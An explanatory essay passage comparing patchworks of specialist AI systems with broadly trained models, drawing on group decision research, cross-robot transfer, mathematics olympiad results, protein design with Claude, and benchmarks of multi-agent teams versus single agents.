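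In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a larger arrangement that he studied on a US Navy ship. Near land, the navigation team worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on each side sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and telephoned the bearings to a third, who wrote them in a log. A fourth drew them as lines on a chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. Nobody did the whole calculation, and the chart reduced a problem in trigonometry to drawing straight lines. Once, the gyrocompass failed as the ship entered harbour, and the sailors had to correct each bearing by hand. Over the next few dozen bearings, they settled into a new division of the arithmetic that nobody had designed.

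This is a good example of a loosely coupled system doing what no member does alone. But each member was a general intelligence rather than a narrow component, and understood what a position fix was for. Sailors usually moved up through the jobs in order, so the person drawing the lines had once taken bearings and could spot one that looked wrong. The reorganisation after the compass failed depended on people who could all do arithmetic and talk about the problem, which a telescope and a chart cannot do.

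A common reply to both examples is that a person still supplies the goal. Otto wants to see an exhibition, and the captain decides where the ship should go. Some philosophers hold that an organised group can have goals of its own, but a notebook or chart has none. The reply that people supply the goal is effective against the idea that tools could run themselves. It is a much weaker objection to Drexler's model, in which people also set the goals and services deliver results.

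The evidence from tools therefore supports the idea that memory and calculation can sit in separate parts with narrow interfaces. But every example includes a person, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that narrow parts alone can produce general ability. AI tool use differs from human tool use because the tool may itself be a capable model. A language model can call another language model as easily as a calculator, and then there is no longer a clear distinction between a tool and a colleague.

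### How groups lose what their members know

Human groups are the closest match to a team of AI agents, because every member is generally intelligent and most information passes through language. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested how well groups combine what their members know. Students in groups of four chose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while the other two each had four strengths and four weaknesses.

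When every member read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each member read about all four of A's weaknesses but only two of his strengths, and those two differed from person to person. Together, the members still had every fact, and they knew that their information might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose A. Discussion often made matters worse. In one version, the share of students who preferred the rival B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after.

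Probability explains part of this. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to one member will come up 30% of the time, while one known to all four will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to mention facts that favour the candidate they already prefer.

Psychologists call such a task a *hidden profile*, and the result has held up well. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the facts were scattered among members. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid people for choosing the best candidate, and their groups still did worse than if they had guessed. Groups of language models repeat many of these failures, according to *Consilience* (2026).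 The experiments are a harsher test than most meetings, however, because the researchers arrange the facts so that each member starts out misled.

Better communication would fix only part of the problem. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) studied people who received all the missing facts without having to extract them from a real discussion. Many still kept their original, worse choice. Faulmüller and colleagues compared them with real groups and estimated that almost half of groups would fail even if members exchanged everything and coordinated perfectly. One likely reason is that people look harder for flaws in facts that contradict their opinion. A person who reads all the information before forming an opinion avoids this, which is an advantage of keeping the information in one place.

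### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

More optimistic research suggests that a group's organisation matters more than its members' ability. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 192 groups tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, which they called *c*, accounted for about 43% of the differences in performance, much as *g* does for individuals. The correlation between *c* and the members' average intelligence was only 0.15. Groups scored higher when members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

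If this is right, a group has an ability that depends mainly on how its parts work together, and a well-organised set of modest AI agents might outperform a badly organised set of excellent ones. But Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the finding every time they tried, while no independent attempt had fully succeeded. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the main relationships reliably.

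Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, answered with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They found strong support for a single factor, and the way a group collaborated predicted that factor better than its members' skill did. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro pointed out in *High-performing teams* (2024) that all the data came from the team's own test battery. Rowe and colleagues found two factors in their own experiment, though it had only 29 groups. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley also analysed 22 studies and 1,356 groups in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), and they prefer a model with separate components for collective memory, attention and reasoning under the general factor.

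The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) tested 105 pairs of people on problems with one correct answer. Members' individual intelligence correlated with their pair's collective intelligence at 0.65, compared with Woolley's 0.15. The higher figure is probably somewhat inflated, because one of the three tests for pairs was another version of the test that members took alone. Two people also need less coordination than five. Still, it is plausible that members' ability matters most when a problem has a definite answer, and that good teamwork matters more when the group has to negotiate or plan. Woolley's results are too disputed to show that organisation can make up for weak members in general.

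### Two people or one larger brain

Ngo's claim that one double-sized brain would outdo two ordinary people depends partly on how slowly people communicate. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, with similar rates across 17 languages. The corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two hemispheres, has roughly 200 million fibres. If each carried only one bit per second, the total would be about five million times the rate of speech.

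This comparison exaggerates the difference. Many fibres probably carry overlapping signals, so counting them doesn't measure how much information they carry. Speech also relies on what the listener already knows. An accountant can say "same problem as last March" to a longtime colleague and convey in five words what a stranger would need an hour to learn. But nobody can convey an entire half-formed impression this way, which was Ngo's difficulty with dividing the work on his essay. The comparison makes his claim about brain size more plausible but doesn't prove it.

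*AGIs as collectives* also contains a strong argument for groups. Ngo writes that humans became a threat to chimpanzees because millions of people built up knowledge over generations, making humanity as a whole far more capable, rather than because one human was clever enough to take over the world. Human groups therefore support the patchwork side by showing how much many separate minds can eventually achieve, though they also support the integration side because they perform much worse when they have to combine scattered facts in a single decision.

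AI agents don't have the same limits. Ngo notes that they could exchange data at an arbitrarily high rate. A person speaking at 150 words a minute would need about 11 hours to read a 100,000-word file aloud, while a model can process it within minutes if the file fits in its working memory. Agents may also be able to share their internal representations instead of text. If a model represents each word as 8,000 numbers of 16 bits, that is 128,000 bits per word, whereas choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. Much of the additional data may be useless to another agent, but an exact copy of the model could read it directly, while a different model would need training to interpret it.

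Copying can also help avoid the hidden profile problem. Developers can give every copy all the information, as in the groups that chose correctly 83% of the time. If the copies have already settled on a bad answer, developers can start a new copy that has no opinion yet and show it all the facts. A human committee would have to find and brief a new member. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so four of them may notice little more than one would alone.

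## Does training one system on many tasks give it abilities that specialists lack?

Identical copies of a model share the same mistakes and the same useful abilities because they learned from the same training. Developers train general models on a wide range of tasks, from translating Greek to debugging software. Training on one task can improve performance at another, which researchers call *transfer*, or worsen it, which they call *interference* or negative transfer. If transfer outweighs interference, a broadly trained model could have abilities that no specialist would acquire from its own data.

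### How shared weights help or harm

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights. Each task has a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss (a measure of error) fastest. Training moves the weights a small step, of size η, in the opposite direction. If *g*ᴀ and *g*ʙ are the gradients for tasks A and B, a step for A changes the loss on B by roughly

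Δ*L*ʙ ≈ −η (*g*ᴀ · *g*ʙ)

When the gradients for tasks A and B are less than 90° apart, their dot product is positive and training on A also reduces the error on B, but when they are more than 90° apart, training on A increases it. In a model with two weights, for example, if task A has a gradient of (3, 1), a training step on A with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on a task with gradient (1, 2) by 0.05 and raises the loss on a task with gradient (−1, 2) by 0.01. Separately trained specialists share no weights, so they get neither the benefit nor the harm.

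Whether two tasks conflict often depends on what information the model has. Suppose a model learns to read both British and American invoices. The date 03/04 means 3 April on a British invoice and 4 March on an American one. If nothing on the page indicates the country, the model can only learn which meaning is more common. If the page includes the customer's address and the model has enough weights to store both conventions, it can get every date right. What it learns about discounts and refunds from British invoices will still help it read American ones.

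### Robots that learn from other robots

Robotics is a good field for studying transfer because data are scarce and success is easy to count. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. On robots with little data of their own, a model trained on the whole collection succeeded about 50% more often than the models individual laboratories had built for those robots. On robots with plenty of data, the same model did no better than one trained on a single robot, and only a much larger model benefited from the pooled data.

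*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar pattern across three robots, including a two-armed robot called ALOHA and a humanoid. Models trained on one robot's data did poorly when tested on skills that appeared only in another's, while models trained on data from all three did much better. With the combined training, the humanoid could perform some skills that appeared only in ALOHA's data. ALOHA already had a large dataset, so adding the other robots' recordings helped it less. It gained more from a training method designed to align the movements of different robots.

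More variety can also help with robots that were absent from training. In *H-Zero* (2025), walking controllers trained on more kinds of robot did better on unfamiliar ones, especially if the training robots had very different bodies. *OXE-AugE* (2025) altered existing recordings so that they appeared to show other robots. Models trained on recordings altered to show the target robot succeeded in 26 to 65% of trials, depending on the robot. Models trained on several robots other than the target often did about as well.

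The strongest counter-evidence is in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), which compared two versions of one model. One was trained on the multi-robot Open X-Embodiment collection and the other on a large dataset recorded on a single type of robot. Both then learned to control a simulated Franka arm. The single-robot version overtook the multi-robot version, which had learned faster at the start and whose training data included Franka arms and the same simulator. The paper attributes this to better data, so the result shows only that good recordings from one robot can be more useful than mixed recordings from many, not that variety is useless.

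Two papers help explain when sharing training across robots works. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) found that choosing demonstrations that correspond across robots helped much more than adding variety, particularly when the robots had different grippers. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compared shared and separate controllers trained on the same recordings. With expert recordings, the shared controller did as well as the separate ones. When most of the recordings came from poor attempts and the robots varied widely, sharing made some robots perform worse, an effect that neither the poor data nor the sharing had alone.

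*Being-H0.5* (2026) comes closest to comparing a generalist with specialists directly. Versions adapted to one robot performed best on most kinds of task, but a single version for all robots was close behind. Without broad pretraining, the all-robot version did much worse than the equivalent specialist. The best specialists had also started with broad pretraining, so the results support training broadly and then specialising over training narrowly from the start. The all-robot version also occasionally completed some tasks on a robot for which nobody had recorded those tasks.

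### Specialised language models

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model, on text that was about half financial. Within months, other researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on several financial tests. In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model adapted to medical questions, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then reached 90.2% with GPT-4 without further medical training, by giving the model worked examples similar to each question and combining several of its answers.

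These results don't isolate the effect of breadth, because GPT-4 was trained with far more computing power than BloombergGPT and Nori's prompting method took considerable effort. But the results do show that a specialist model has to outperform the next year's general models as well as those of its own year. A small advantage from medical data can disappear when a developer releases a better general model, unless someone repeats the medical training on the new model.

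### The Mathematical Olympiad

In 2024 two specialised systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants under 20 write proofs for six problems. A general language model reached the gold-medal standard a year later.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how two specialised systems divided the work. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and trained on each proof it found. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts by fixed rules. After people translated the problems into formal language by hand, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, while some of the other problems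 took up to three days. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, so the total was 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general language model, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, which removed the need for a human translator. OpenAI reached the same score with a general reasoning model that had no internet access or tools.

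Gemini's breadth wasn't enough by itself. Luong and Lockhart also mention extra training on proofs and multi-step reasoning, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints about the Olympiad. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5%, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. But a Google DeepMind researcher said that a version with no Olympiad problems or special instructions got the same 35 points, so the improvement seems to have come mostly from training in reasoning and more time to think, rather than from coaching for the contest. Two months later, Lin and Cheng (2025) announced in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that a model from the same line had also reached gold standard in programming, which a geometry engine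 could not have done.

The 2024 systems weren't purely specialised either, and general training contributed to their success. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, and Google DeepMind produced much of its practice material by having a version of Gemini translate about a million problems into Lean. The general model of 2025 also benefited from another year of progress, so comparing it with the 2024 systems is not a controlled test of the two designs.

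By 2026 the contest could no longer separate the best systems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, then the lightest model in its family, earned all 42 points. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Наздогнав людей* (2026), reports that an investor gave the problems to four more systems, which all scored 42 by his account. Three came from developers of general models and the fourth from Axiom Math, a mathematics start-up. General models had caught up with specialised mathematics systems on these problems, but specialisation may still have been useful on harder ones.

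### Proteins, where specialists remain

General models have started to use the specialist models that predict protein shapes, rather than replacing them. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports an experiment in which two versions of Claude, the company's general model, designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets, often the first step towards a drug. Claude picked a site on each target, generated candidates with publicly available design models, and used other specialist models to predict which would bind. Outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was 22.6% to 35.1%, depending on the version of Claude and the set-up, compared with the usual 10 to 15%.

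Claude used the same kinds of tools as human protein designers, so its higher success rate needs explaining. *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem, but maybe bi[o]hub has* (Wilke, 2026) attributes it mainly to ESMFold2, a new specialist model that Claude used to score its designs. Biohub, which developed ESMFold2, reports that the model leads standard tests of predicting how proteins interact. Claude's instructions specified ESMFold2, so Claude didn't discover the model's advantages itself. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) says these instructions, which ran to about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), contained the working knowledge of a whole design campaign, although they did not specify a binding site or a sequence for any target. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) accordingly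 credits Claude with managing specialist models well rather than with learning protein physics.

The results fit Horsman's reading. When both versions of Claude worked on many targets at once with the same tools, their success rates were only four percentage points apart. The highest rate, 35.1%, came when Claude worked on one target at a time, but it was also allowed more than twice as much computing power per target. Comparing Claude with a fixed script that followed the same instructions would better show how much Claude's own judgement added.

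Protein structure prediction suits a separate tool because very little information is lost in the hand-off. A protein's sequence is a string of letters, so the general model can send the complete input in a few lines and get back a structure with confidence scores. ESMFold2, one such tool, is still broad within its own field. It draws on patterns from proteins across evolution, so it probably benefits from transfer between protein families, much as a language model benefits from transfer between subjects.

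General models can also make specialists faster. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rewrote the code that runs seven biology models, making them up to 2.5 times faster with identical outputs. In *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (Anthropic, 2026), a general-purpose research model did this for more than 30 models in under four weeks, with an average speed-up of about four times. A specialist that runs four times faster is harder to replace, so better general models can keep specialised ones in use for longer.

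Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories that tested the designs, expects general models to continue planning the work, specialist models to continue predicting and designing, and automated laboratories to continue measuring the results. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that the planner is a broadly trained model, as Ngo thought it would have to be.

### A mathematical argument for specialists

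Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, argue that sending each task to a specialist is better in principle than training one model on everything. They first try to prove that a single model must compromise. For a model with one weight θ, their penalty for the compromise is

ε = Σₖ ½ αₖ *H*ₖ (θ − θₖ)²

where αₖ is the share of task *k* in the training mix, θₖ is the best weight for that task, and *H*ₖ measures how sharply errors increase as the weight moves away from θₖ. Suppose two tasks are equally common, both have *H* = 2, and their best weights are 0 and 2. The best compromise is 1, with a penalty of 1, while two specialists would pay no penalty. Liao and colleagues call this the Average Trap, and expect the penalty to grow as the range of tasks widens.

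The proof assumes that each task has one best setting of the weights nearby, and that these settings differ between tasks. But a large network can usually do a task equally well with many settings, and some of them may suit other tasks too. In the example, a second weight of 2 that acts only on inputs from the second task would remove the conflict, just as the customer's address did for the invoices. Liao and colleagues reply that the penalty remains in realistic networks as long as the gradients conflict. Yet they next assume a model big enough to fit all its training examples exactly, and once a model does that, every task's gradient on those examples is zero, so the gradients cannot conflict.

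The two designs also differ in how much data they need. If the inputs for all tasks together vary along *D* independent dimensions, the error of a single model trained on *N* examples falls roughly as *N*^(−1/*D*). With *K* specialists, each facing at most *d* dimensions, the error is roughly *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*). With five tasks of four dimensions each (so *D* is 20) and 100 million examples, the single model's error is about 0.40 and the specialists' is 0.05, leaving out constants. To halve its error, the single model would need about a million times as much data (2²⁰), while the specialists would need 16 times as much (2⁴).

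This enormous advantage depends on several assumptions:

- The tasks separate perfectly, and the features that matter for one are irrelevant to the others.
- The router, which chooses a specialist for each input, almost never chooses wrongly.
- Every task has abundant data.
- The single model makes no use of the structure in its data, and has to learn about all 20 dimensions as if any combination of inputs could occur.

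The gap depends mostly on the last assumption. Ryumei Nakada and Masaaki Imaizumi proved in 2020 that a deep network's error can depend on the number of dimensions the data actually occupy, rather than the number of inputs. If a single model can find the simple structure that the specialists are given in advance, most of the gap disappears.

Liao and colleagues relax two of the other assumptions. First, they allow for routing mistakes, which become more common as the number of specialists grows, and conclude that adding specialists beyond an optimal number does harm. Second, they consider tasks that share part of their structure. If half the structure is common to all tasks, the penalty for compromise is halved. In their formula, the specialists' advantage shrinks as the overlap grows and disappears only when the overlap is complete.

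However, this correction includes the reduction in interference but not the gain from transfer. Liao and colleagues divide the training data among the specialists, so with five tasks of equal size, each specialist has to learn the shared half from a fifth of the examples, while a single model can learn it from all of them. This difference matters most when data are scarce, as with the robots, and Liao and colleagues explicitly set such cases aside. Their result therefore supports specialists for tasks that have little in common and plenty of data, which reasonably describes protein folding and bookkeeping. It is much weaker evidence for using separate specialists for bookkeeping and writing a commentary on the accounts, which have more in common.

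They also point to the success of mixture-of-experts models, which include the 2017 translation model that Drexler cited. All of these models are weak evidence for separate specialists, because developers train their parts together.

### Why teams of agents don't settle the question

Liao and colleagues define each agent as having its own independent parameters, but their examples of successful agentic AI are products such as Codex and Claude Code, in which general language models work through a scaffold. Many teams of agents divide the work by role. In Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, for example, agents can start other agents, and a reviewer checks citations and calculations. But the agents in a team are usually copies of one model. Some teams combine a large model with a smaller, cheaper one, though the smaller one has usually been trained broadly too.

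A team of copies of one model is loosely connected in memory and control, but its members all share the same training. One agent can spot an error in another's code because both learned to program from the same data. So even if such a team outperforms a single agent, that doesn't show that separately trained specialists would do as well. It also doesn't directly support patchwork AGI, which requires a group whose members are not individually general.

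A fair test would compare a group of specialist models, each trained separately from scratch and able to exchange only text, with a single model trained on all the same data using the same total computing power. If the specialists did as well on tasks that draw on several fields at once, shared training would be unnecessary. Developers have little commercial reason to build such a group, since they can adapt one broadly trained model to fill every role.

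## When does a team of AI agents do better than one?

The agents in most teams are copies of one model, so comparing a team with a single agent tests the effect of shared memory and control, but not of shared training.

### Copies, leads and peers

The loosest kind of team is a set of independent copies that never communicate. Each attempts the whole job, and a program collects the results or picks one. In a centralised team, a lead agent divides the job, gives the pieces to helpers and combines what they return. In a decentralised team, peers message one another and try to agree. Hybrid teams have a lead but also let the helpers talk to each other. For the company's quarterly report, independent copies would each write a full report. A lead would send one helper to the sales database and another to the bank statements, while peers would debate why profit rose.

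Independent copies are useful only to the extent that they fail on different occasions. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe this with a simple model. Suppose that one copy fails with probability ε, and that in a fraction ρ of cases all the copies succeed or fail together. The chance that all *N* copies fail is then

ρε + (1 − ρ)ε^*N*

If each copy fails on 30% of tasks and the failures are independent, five copies will all fail on about 0.25% of tasks. If ρ is 0.4, all five will fail on 12% of tasks, and a thousand copies would all fail almost as often.

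Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggest that copies of a model can behave very similarly. When 30 agents began writing a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In another experiment, agents had to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. They ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other.

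### Equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison so far in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested a single agent and the four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, so the agents in a team had to split the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

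| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web navigation | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
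| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

These are relative changes, so the 9% gain on web navigation means the success rate rose from 31.8% to 34.7%. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

The financial questions were easy to split into parts. A single agent searched for news and then for company filings, and didn't get far into either. A lead agent could send one helper to the news, another to the filings and a third to look at the effects on operations. This resembles the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues used to illustrate patchwork AGI, though the helpers here were general models rather than narrow specialists. It shows that dividing the work can help a lot even when a single agent has all the tools.

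The planning tasks involved almost no work that a team could divide. To make a wall in *Minecraft*, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the grid and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting.

Coordination also left fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a centralised team about 28. If both used 4,800 tokens, the single agent had roughly 670 reasoning tokens per turn and the team had 170. Hybrid teams took 44 turns and did slightly worse overall than centralised ones.

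In web navigation, centralised teams with strong helpers and a weak lead did better than those with a strong lead and weak helpers, for all three companies' models. This is only mild evidence against Ngo's worry that the overseer of a set of services would need to be the most capable part, because finding a page on the web may need less planning than most jobs.

The newest of the nine models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and the best current models are much better at working alone for a long time. The difference between tasks that can be divided and tasks that can't should still hold for newer models, but the exact percentages probably won't.

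### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to help when a single agent was weak and to hurt when that agent alone succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, but coordinating the team still takes effort. If this pattern holds, teams will become less useful as models improve.

The 45% figure comes from a statistical model of success rates across all 260 combinations. In that model, adding agents has a small positive effect (0.040) and a negative effect that grows with the single agent's score (−0.236). The two effects cancel at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average score, which is about 45%.

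The 45% threshold is uncertain. The margin of error on the 0.040 includes zero, so the effects could cancel well above or below it. The −0.236 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for results on the same benchmark being related, and there were only six benchmarks. The single agent's score still predicts success in general after that adjustment, but this mostly means that teams, like single agents, do better on easier tasks. It doesn't show that teams stop helping on those tasks.

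The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each combination had only 20 tasks, and luck alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a single agent that can solve half of all such tasks happens to solve 13 of its 20. An equally good team will probably solve about 10, so using a team will seem to hurt performance. If the agent happens to solve only 7, the same team will seem to help.

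Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers. To reduce the effect of luck, they measured each model's ability on different tasks from the ones whose results they were predicting. In their team of agents, one agent talked to the customer, another operated the database and a third advised on company policy.

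The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. On average it lost by 28 percentage points. In the two combinations where the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a benefit from a team, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on token use, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

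However, the team was handicapped because the agent that made the plans couldn't see the exact description of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for changes exactly as written. The models were also small or cheap, such as GPT-5 mini. Replacing the simulated customer with a different one turned the tie into a 10-point win for the team. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this particular team, but weaker evidence about the point, if any, at which teams stop being worthwhile.

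### Crowded memory and lossy messages

A theoretical argument for the single agent comes from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let *C* be everything a single agent can see, *M* a message that summarises it for another agent, and *Y* the correct answer. A theorem called the data processing inequality says that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

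where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Someone with the full accounts can always write the summary and then work from that, so a person who has only the summary can never be in a better position.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. With equal thinking budgets, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best in every case, except when the budget was only 100 tokens, which is too little for useful reasoning. The models tested, including Gemini 2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, are also no longer current.

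The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information it has. Real models get worse as their working memory fills up, so a helper with a short, clean summary may do better than an agent with all the facts and a lot of clutter. Anchan and Sen's model compares the performance lost to a long memory with the performance lost in a hand-off.

In one illustrative example, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. Its chance of a mistake is about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. A fresh agent starts again near 1%, but each hand-off has a 2% chance of ruining the job. If a new agent takes over after every five transactions, the relay will correctly complete 71% of ledgers with 20 transactions, while a single agent will complete 57%. With 100 transactions, the relay will complete 16% and the single agent almost none. But if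 each hand-off goes wrong 10% of the time, the single agent will do slightly better on the shorter ledger.

Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for one model on a real ledger task and predicted that the relay would overtake the single agent at about 10 transactions. The relay did better at 20, 50 and 100, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test ledgers short enough for the single agent to do better, so the crossover at about 10 is still only a prediction.

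This helps reconcile the two sets of results. The *Minecraft* tasks took only a few steps, so a single agent's memory never filled up, and using a team added hand-offs without any benefit. The ledger task also consisted of dependent steps, but there were many of them and the state to pass on was simple. A single agent can get much the same benefit by writing itself a summary and clearing its memory, though it then loses information as a team does at a hand-off.

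### Catching errors and passing them on

A second agent can catch a mistake or build on it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The paper also reports that independent copies amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but those figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens the agents used. Centralised teams, which have a lead agent, did better than independent copies on some kinds of mistake. They failed to use an earlier fact they needed in 8% of cases, compared with 24% for independent copies.

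*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in records of seven popular multi-agent systems at work. They fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. For example, agents might repeat steps the team had already completed or lose track of the conversation. The systems ran on models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the list is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does now.

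Some of these failures depend on how closely the agents work together. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps and lost conversation histories don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own records, but agents that work for different people and hold private information can fail in ways that an ordinary team doesn't.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, recommends dividing work by the information each part needs rather than by the type of activity. Research on Asian and European markets can go to separate agents because neither agent needs to know much about the other's work. A single agent should usually plan, write and test a piece of software, because whoever tests the code needs to know why it was written that way. In one of the company's experiments, separate agents for planning, programming, testing and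 reviewing used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

A separate checker can still be useful if it has clear criteria. It can run a program's tests without knowing how the program was written, so the agent that wrote it needs to pass on little information. The most common failure is that the checker runs one or two tests, sees them pass and approves everything.

### Searching software for flaws

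Results from newer models offer some evidence that teams can do more than divide up a fixed list of jobs. In experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to search. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while independent agents searching assigned parts of the code found 21.

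Most of this difference has little to do with cooperation. The team used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. At the same rate per token, the independent agents would have found about 87 flaws with the team's budget. They also had to search within the core code, and about half of the team's 266 flaws were outside it, which leaves about 133. Adjusting for both differences reduces the team's advantage from thirteenfold to about one and a half times, and Anthropic considers the two methods roughly equal per token within the core code.

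The team's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this to beat uncoordinated search in future. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than using either alone. But the experiment had no independent agents that were free to search anywhere, so we can't tell how much of the team's success came from talking to each other and how much from choosing where to look.

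The model also made a large difference. A team of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 in the same arrangement found 41 flaws.

### When agents depend on each other

If one agent misses a security flaw, the others can keep searching. Writing a large program together is harder because a change in one file can break another. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a shared forum and code repository, and 12 hours to write a fantasy game.

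How well the agents coordinated depended heavily on the model. In the groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but got few of them into the finished program. The agents abandoned many of their changes after these conflicted with other agents' work. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

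Giving the agents fixed roles, or making one the chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and action too fast for a human player to follow. The experiment shows that newer models coordinate better, but it had no single agent for comparison, so it doesn't show that a team writes the game better than one agent would.

Anthropic compared groups of four agents with a single agent in a test modelled on the hidden-profile experiments with student groups. Each group chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, with the decisive facts split among its members. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

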